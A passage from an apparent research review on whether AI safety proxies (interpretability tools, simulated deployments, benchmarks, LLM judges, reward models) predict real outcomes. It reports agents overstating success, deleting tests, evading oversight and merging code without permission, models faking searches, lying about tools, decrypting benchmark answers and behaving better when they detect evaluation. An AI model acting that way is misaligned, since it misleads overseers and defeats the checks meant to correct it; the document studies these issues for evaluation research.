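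This study is the closest in this section to a trial-level test. Each tool is an intervention on the investigation, the judge's verdict on the tool's output is the proxy, and the change in the agent's success rate is the effect on the outcome. Twelve tools are too few to validate the proxy, but the clear failures among them are enough to reject it.

The researchers relied on that proxy themselves because running the full agent for every design decision would have taken too long. They developed their tools with quick tests on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against confession. That may partly explain why the tools did so poorly on the models trained more strongly against confession.

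The agent's success is also a proxy. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the same tools much better. All the main results come from studying versions of one language model. The ranking of tools could change with a different agent or a different model under study, so a team choosing tools today should repeat the comparison with its own agent and model.

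### The dispute over proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that its field was measuring the wrong things. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judging them by reconstruction and sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say how a smaller reconstruction error would affect anything a researcher wanted to do. The team now regards this approach as a significant mistake.

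The team learned more by using autoencoders for practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable latents would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they were looking for, building a dataset for it worked better. The team therefore cut back its work on autoencoders.

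It proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", which have an objective result and track progress towards a larger goal, such as detecting hidden aims in future AI systems. One such task is to plant a goal in a model and see whether researchers who do not know the goal can find it. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make them believe they had come closer to the larger goal.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened that recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one, despite the effort that had gone into them.

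*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the approach but warns of Goodhart's law, under which the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from its goal. Google DeepMind accepts this and gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score and miss every strategic lie. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the task when it stops tracking the goal.

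A more basic objection is that success on measurable tasks will displace understanding as the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field cannot keep separate measures of progress for understanding and for useful interventions, because the second will displace the first. One of its examples is a tool that describes a model's activity in words. Researchers cannot trace which part of the activity produced the description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. Such a tool could do well on a task without improving anyone's understanding of the model.

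The DeepMind team replies that a task can measure understanding directly. If researchers think they know why a model deceives people, they should be able to predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. This answers part of the objection, since a wrong explanation will usually lead to wrong predictions. But a correct prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because several explanations may predict the same result.

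Others doubt that researchers can choose the right tasks in advance, since important discoveries often come from curiosity, with no use in mind. Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Optimising for the rate of misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because enough steering in some direction might produce misbehaviour that has nothing to do with tests. Several of the directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests did not reveal any blackmail, so the 8% figure depends on which direction the researchers used.

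The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should work this way, and thinks Lindsey's group is unusually good at it. It also notes that the group has early access to new models, in which almost any exploration may turn up something interesting. It recommends that most others explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that could prove the idea wrong. The team expects the field to do too much undirected research, because researchers enjoy it.

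By medical standards, most of the evidence for proxy tasks is still at level 3, a plausible mechanism. Whether success "would make us believe" in progress is a question about plausibility, and *AuditBench* gives a reason for caution, because tools that helped on its easier models often made results worse on the harder ones, even though both were versions of the same task. Researchers could collect better evidence by recording how methods rank on today's tasks and checking whether the ranking holds for the next generation of models. With enough methods, that would be a trial-level test.

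### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

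Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of its thinking is visible only in its internal activity. Models have also done harm, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

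Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises these translation tools for reporting thoughts the model did not have, and the fluency of a description does not show whether it is true. Using the tools in monitors provides a partial check on them, because Anthropic can compare the alarms with what investigators later find, but this comparison leaves out incidents that nobody notices.

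## Evaluation proxies under test: from test scores to behaviour and harm in use

Developers can check a test of a whole model after release by counting how often the model misbehaves in public use and comparing the count with the test's forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

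### Simulating a deployment

Most safety tests use prompts written or selected to provoke bad behaviour. They can show that a model will do something harmful, but not how often it will do so in real use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, replay real conversations. They take an anonymised ChatGPT conversation with the current model, pick one of the user's messages at random, delete everything after it and let an unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then grades many of these replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. If it finds hateful content in 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast for real use is also 25 per 100,000.

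After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. The simulated rate is the proxy, the graded rate in real use is the reference outcome, and the intervention is replacing one model with the next.

Eleven of the categories cover forbidden content, such as help with violent crime or encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as the model inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it has not done. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums in its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. This began with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period. An automated audit of the simulated replies would have found it before the release. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was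 fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

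| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that tripled too, reaching 21 times the forecast level.

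Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a traditional test, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine categories of forbidden content. Across three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the traditional test predicted seven. Three of the traditional test's six misses were for extremism, where every model had scored zero. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for the traditional test.

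The team had predicted that the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, but the registered test did not support this (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly moved, so assuming no change was often nearly right. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

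The simulation beat a forecast based on the traditional test in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the team corrected two mistakes in its data after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as a confirmed prediction. The team also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. The forecasts in the table date from April 2026, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

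To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, because the model and the users were the same. The simulated rates often differed from the real ones, and this accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect reproduction of ChatGPT's software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main discrepancy, so later forecasts may be better.

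### What this validates

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is not enough to validate the forecasts as a surrogate, because pooling unlike categories can inflate a correlation, just as pooling unlike interventions can. Every model invents facts far more often than it praises extremists, so forecasts that captured only such differences between categories would still correlate with the real rates.

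A release decision depends on the change from the old model to the new one. Williams and colleagues publish enough data to calculate this for the nine categories of forbidden content:

α = log (simulated rate of the new model / simulated rate of the old model)

β = log (real rate of the new model / real rate of the old model)

Across the 27 pairs, the correlation between α and β is about 0.60 (R² = 0.36). The true relationship is probably stronger, because some rates rest on very few replies, such as about four for GPT-5.1's extremism rate. But the 27 pairs come from only three releases, so they are more like hospitals in a single drug trial than 27 separate drugs, and three interventions are too few to validate a proxy at the trial level.

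A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), offers some evidence across more models. It replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, it ranked the models by their simulated rates and by their real rates, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. Researchers without access to private conversations can therefore learn something about which model is worse. The method was much weaker for six categories involving tool use and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large. WildChat contains little of that kind of work.

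Sheahan and Carroll also found that 11 models from several companies ranked almost the same on WildChat as on Petri, the automatic auditing program (a correlation of 0.97). This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Both may measure a general tendency that extends to serious harm. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as overconfidence, in which case the agreement is not evidence about serious harm.

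The real misbehaviour rates also have a weakness, because OpenAI compared models that people used in different months. The median variation in these rates within a single model's life was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Users' habits change and OpenAI updates ChatGPT's standing instructions, so some of the apparent effect of a new model may come from these changes. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same two weeks would isolate the new model's effect.

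Repeating that for many updates, including new instructions, extra rounds of training and major releases, would show whether changes in the simulated rate predict changes in the real one. OpenAI would also need small trial releases of some updates that looked bad in simulation, where that is safe, so that the log doesn't contain only updates that looked good.

After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the observed failures. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This report is relevant because it claims a link between changes in test results and changes in behaviour in use, but it covers a single case, and OpenAI rebuilt the model's monitoring at the same time.

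Some harms would escape the simulation even if it passed such a test:

- **Errors that the grader makes both times.** The same grader produces the forecast and the real rate. If it overlooks a subtle lie in both, the forecast looks accurate. To detect deception, it often relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model intends.
- **Rare disasters.** A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.
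- **New uses.** Old conversations do not contain requests that only a more capable model, or one with new tools, would attract.
- **Excluded users.** The ChatGPT data leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and software that calls the model directly.
- **What happens next.** The simulation stops after one reply, and even the real rate counts bad replies, not people harmed by them.

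### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. An intervention can therefore improve the test score without improving behaviour in use. For example, new training might make a model better at detecting tests and more careful whenever it detects one, while its users see no change.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. A separate copy of the model read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were one clue. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62–76% of transcripts, compared with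 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is the method's clearest advantage over traditional tests.

Newer models think about tests even more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for this model as 43%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's figure is lower partly because it counts only transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggests that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game'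 safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness until recently but came close to American ones within a few months.

These percentages do not show how much the scores are off, or in which direction. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. In both settings, an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about.

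Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true purpose shifted their success rate substantially, and telling them a false purpose shifted it in the opposite direction. A model that knows it is being tested therefore still has to work out what the testers want.

A gap between test and use does not by itself make the test useless for comparing versions. If a test understates every version's success by ten points, the ten points cancel when one version's score is subtracted from another's. In general,

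measured change = real change + (new version's gap − old version's gap)

The danger is that the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use changes from one model version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how much this could matter. It reports an experiment in which two of Anthropic's models were given a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer model therefore improved by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so half of the larger improvement depends on a sentence that no real user would write.

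This result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and the author calls it very tentative. It also seems to conflict with the finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes nothing. The results may differ because the added line hinted at the benchmark's purpose by saying that it measured behaviour, or because Fable 5.2 is a newer model that responds differently.

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment described earlier, misbehaviour rose when researchers weakened the model's internal recognition of tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, adds that the features they chose for this had become more prominent during alignment training, and that many of them concerned fake or suspicious content. The training meant to improve the model's behaviour may therefore have improved its test scores partly by making it more likely to suspect that it was being tested.

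A model's recognition of a test can distort measurements of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, on a test of finding obscure information on the web, the model in some cases recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A higher score obtained this way is not evidence that the model would search better when there is no answer key to find.

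How far a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use depends on how well it can tell them apart. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives a limit on this difference. A simple version uses the best possible detector of tests, with access to everything the model knows when it acts. If that detector flags 60% of test cases and 50% of real ones, the rate of any misbehaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points between them. For GPT-5.2 and traditional tests, even an ordinary detector's flag rates differ by more than 93 points, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Santos-Grueiro also trained small models to ignore the cues that distinguish tests from real use, which often suppressed the misbehaviour, but in some cases stronger training brought it back.

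### Making tests more realistic

Developers can try to remove the cues from the tests instead. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this for Petri. In Petri, one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the model under test. Before each step, a copy of the tested model points out what looks artificial in the auditor's draft, and the auditor revises it. Another copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

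The researchers measured the result by showing the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The share of comparisons in which the model chose the audit rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. For coding tasks, running the tested model inside the software that real coding agents use also helped, and combining the two methods worked best.

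In more realistic audits, scores for worrying behaviour rose for both Claude models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after finding documented wrongdoing and being told bluntly to drop the matter. The realistic audits never put it in exactly that position. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when they were stated openly but often went along with them when they were buried in routine work. A company choosing between these models could therefore choose differently depending on how realistic its audit was.

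The realistic audits use extra computing power that could instead go to longer audits, which uncovered more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. They also drifted from what they were supposed to test, especially for GPT-5.5.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the results of their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an untested model on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the responses to the agent's commands. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. At first, it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past responses to similar commands and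 read-only versions of network services.

For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built a benchmark of 904 scenarios and asked people to rate a sample of them for realism. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5. The scores from their LLM judge also correlated at 0.84 with people's scores. These checks are worth doing, but a model may still recognise a scenario as a test when people find it realistic, and neither check shows that models with better scores behave better in use.

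Even a test that a model can't distinguish from real use could cover the wrong situations. Realism is therefore one more proxy, and to validate it researchers would need to show that changes in scores on more realistic tests predict changes in outcomes in real use better than the old scores do.

### From biology questions to a laboratory

Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge are further removed from harm, because a person has to act on the model's answers. By 2025, language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting, which raised the concern that they could help a beginner make a virus.

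Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

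The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three. People with the models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval includes both a large benefit and a large handicap. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17% succeed with a model, which would matter a great deal. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect even a doubling of the success rate. By the usual calculation, it would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

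Other measurements showed signs of a modest benefit. Among participants with a model, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without one (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

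The transcripts suggest why models with high scores helped participants so little. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a beginner could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A benchmark does not measure whether a novice can ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or carry out a delicate procedure by hand.

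The trial therefore found that models that outscored experts on benchmarks did not bring novices up to expert level. It did not test whether a *rise* in benchmark scores predicts a rise in what novices can do. Every participant with a model had the same choice of mid-2025 models, so the trial provides only one estimate of the effect. Models have improved greatly since, and people have had more practice in using them. If the obstacle in 2025 was wrong DNA sequences, a model that gets them right could make a sudden difference, but if it was poor manual skill, even large gains on the benchmarks might add little.

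A further trial could assign people to use the internet alone, a mid-2025 model or a current one. The difference between the two model groups would show how much people's laboratory performance changes with a known rise in benchmark scores. Several such comparisons between models of different ability would begin to show whether the scores can predict this effect. Until then, a developer should not use the 2025 result to dismiss a high score from a newer model.

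### From coding benchmarks to working software

The same question is easier to study in software, where the work is harmless and the outcome is known within hours or days. Hong and colleagues cite a similarly surprising result from a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, at a time when scores on coding benchmarks were rising fast. That trial, too, tested only one generation of tools, so it does not show whether the next rise in scores would make developers faster.

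Part of the gap arises because the benchmarks usually score code with automatic checks, which an agent can pass without doing the work. peralice tried Fable 5.2 on a task with a known scoring flaw from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for coding agents. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the benchmark measured, and tuned its solution to the test data. The program would therefore perform worse on other data than its score suggests.

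*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions included a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% included a severe case of an agent evading oversight. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the project's tests. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission, which a benchmark that checks only the finished code would miss.

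To validate a coding benchmark, researchers could randomly assign real tasks from a software project to a dozen or more versions of an agent. The project's maintainers would then decide which changes to accept without knowing which version wrote them. If the versions that gain most on the benchmark also gain most in accepted changes, the benchmark is useful for comparing new versions, even if maintainers always accept far fewer changes than the score would lead one to expect. Measuring changes in severe misbehaviour would take more data. Showing that a new version had halved the rate from 2% to 1% would require about 2,300 sessions with each version, which is feasible for a popular coding tool but not for a small laboratory.

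## Oversight proxies under test: automatic judges, reward models and process scores

Oversight of AI systems depends on careful human judgement, such as a maintainer reading and testing an agent's code before deciding whether to keep it, but models now produce far more work than people can read. Developers therefore use LLM judges to grade finished work, reward models to score outputs during training, and process scores to rate how an agent went about a task. Researchers who study how people might supervise more capable systems often use weak models in place of people in their experiments.

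### When a judge is less accurate in one arm

Suppose a judge marks each reply as good or bad. Its sensitivity is the share of good replies that it marks good, and its specificity is the share of bad replies that it marks bad. If a share p of an arm's replies are good, then

pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The second term is the bad replies that the judge passes by mistake. If the judge is equally accurate in both arms, subtracting the control arm's pass rate from the treated arm's gives

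measured effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. The judge's mistakes shrink the effect but do not change its direction. Schultzberg shows that they also leave the trial-level R² unchanged, as long as the multiplier is the same in every experiment. A team that keeps changing its judge or the judge's instructions breaks that condition, which generally lowers R².

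If the judge's accuracy differs between the arms, the measured effect has an extra term:

(change in sensitivity) × p − (change in specificity) × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of good replies in the treated arm. In Schultzberg's example from earlier, a change raised that share from 63% to 65% but lowered the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87. The extra term is −0.03 × 0.65, or −1.95 points. Adding it to the 1.70-point gain that would have been measured at constant sensitivity gives an apparent loss of 0.25 points. A 2.6-point fall in sensitivity would have hidden the gain completely.

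When harm is rare, a judge's specificity affects the flag rate more than its sensitivity does. Suppose 2% of transcripts are harmful, and a new writing style reduces the judge's false alarms from 5% of harmless transcripts to 4%. The flag rate falls by about one point, or half the true rate of harm, even though that rate hasn't changed. A one-point change in sensitivity would move the flag rate by only 0.02 points.

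To find such a difference, people have to label outputs from both arms with the judge's own rubric. With labels from the control arm alone, the team would have confirmed the 0.90 and 0.95 and missed the problem. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87, the team would need to label about 2,800 replies per arm to get about 1,800 good ones. With 300 labels per arm, the standard error of the estimated difference in sensitivity would be more than 3 points.

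A smaller sample can still bound the true effect. If the team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between the arms, a measured effect of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. The team can also use the labels to correct the measured effect directly by applying prediction-powered inference to each arm separately.

### Judges that favour similar models

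Unequal error is a particular risk when the intervention is a new model, because a judge may favour outputs from its own model or from similar ones. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that models often grade badly on the questions they answer wrongly, which can look like self-preference. The paper tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than it prefers a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model.

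In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models make selections instead of writing text. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference, and after adjustment for quality and severity they showed a small preference for others' selections. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Removing names before grading is therefore an easy precaution.

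*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges from four model families and found that they favour models that tend to make the same mistakes as the judges themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites later evidence that judges also favour models from their own family when grading against a rubric.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope because their errors overlap. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting brought little gain for this reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on all seven sets of graded items, judges agreed with each other more closely than with the correct labels. In at least 82 of 84 cases where one specialised judge was confidently wrong, the median of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer.

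How well judges match people depends on the task. *When the Judge Changes* measures agreement beyond chance with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge reached 0.753 on one dataset, where people reached 0.920, and 0.620 on a noisier one, where people reached 0.562. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agree with people about the quality of debate speeches as much as people agree with each other, although strong models tend to give lower scores.

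These studies compare verdicts on single outputs. Few teams have compared the effects a learned score estimates with real effects. Li and colleagues did so at Meta with a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its calls that were right with the share of real effects it caught, was 75.8% on a set of comparisons that included development data, but only 34.3% on the 113 later comparisons. After the team combined the classifier with other signals and calibrated the result against real experiments, the F1 scores were 82.9% and 81.1%.

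### Reward models and the models they train

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Testing a reward model properly means training a language model with it, which is expensive, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark by counting how often each one picks the better answer from a fixed set.

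For reward models, the benchmark score is the proxy, and the quality of the language model trained with the reward model is the outcome. If every reward model is used to train the same starting model, each one gives a treatment effect, so this evidence is closer to the trial level than a judge's agreement with human labels is.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the first reward model benchmark explicitly linked to human preferences among fully trained language models. They calculated 12 measures in 12 domains, then trained language models and had people compare them on a public platform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questioned whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts the results of training.

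The largest follow-up is *RewardBench 2* (2025), which has 1,865 prompts and mostly asks the reward model to find the one correct answer among four. Its first test covered 113 reward models and involved no training. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, averaged over seven tasks. If the 113 models count as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.91, so its lower end falls just below the German agency's standard of 0.85 for a highly reliable surrogate.

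The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of training. The developers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced poor language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model, mainly because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. Picking among finished answers and training a model should therefore count as separate intervention classes.

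*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for the difference. A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, but during training the reward model scores whatever the language model currently produces.

Another reason is that benchmark accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some matter more than others, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically for a simplified model of training. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never gives has little effect, while a high score for a bad answer can ruin the training. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because if mediocre answers are common and excellent ones rare, accurate scores may keep the language model stuck on the mediocre answers for a long time. In experiments, weighting mistakes by their harm usually improved the correlation with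 training results, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A reward model that writes out its reasoning can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between reward models' accuracy on one benchmark and the quality of the models trained with them. When the researchers also checked the reasoning, the correlation was 0.95. The comparison somewhat overstates the new measure's advantage, because accuracy varied only between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow tends to weaken a correlation. The sample also included reward models that the researchers had trained to reason well.

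*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results when the reward models were used to pick answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a model. The correlation was at most 0.14 for the two comparison datasets. All the published correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the researchers ranked only six reward models. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

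More accurate judges can also train worse models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes to pick the better of two stories. Some reasoned before answering and some answered at once. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained the better story-writing model, according to the same reference judge. In one comparison, the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other model peaked at 961.

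Human readers might disagree with those ratings. The reference judge is a language model that matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. It answers without reasoning, and the researchers trained it by the same method as the judges that performed better, so it may share their biases. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

### What a process score adds

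A process score rates the steps an agent took, such as whether it investigated a problem before trying to fix it. By the time a team calculates the score, it usually knows whether the finished work passes the visible checks and what the work cost. The score is useful if it improves on predictions from those two facts, a property psychologists call incremental validity. For example, the scores of a judge that marks down every program that crashes will correlate with quality, but they add no information for a team that can already see the crashes.

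Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured incremental validity directly. They asked agents to write tests for known bugs in seven Python projects. A developer can see at once whether such a test fails on the faulty code, but the test might be failing for a reason unrelated to the bug. A test counted as good only if it also passed once the researchers applied the real fix, passed again on a second run, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the fix. Of the agents' 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 produced a good one.

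Five versions of a judge, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then rated every attempt on five aspects of the work. The results are in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 for guessing).

| Judge | AUC alone | Gain over status and cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.642 | 0.014 (−0.011 to 0.050) |
| 8 billion | 0.676 | 0.020 (−0.014 to 0.060) |
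| 14 billion | 0.665 | 0.023 (−0.006 to 0.065) |
| 14 billion, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.057) |
| 32 billion | 0.728 | 0.050 (0.013 to 0.095) |

Status and cost, which the team already knew, reached 0.826 on their own, more than even the best judge. That judge added some information to them, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, supplied most of the same information. With eight such counts in the baseline, the gain from adding the judge fell to 0.020, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.048. A team should therefore log these counts before paying for a judge.

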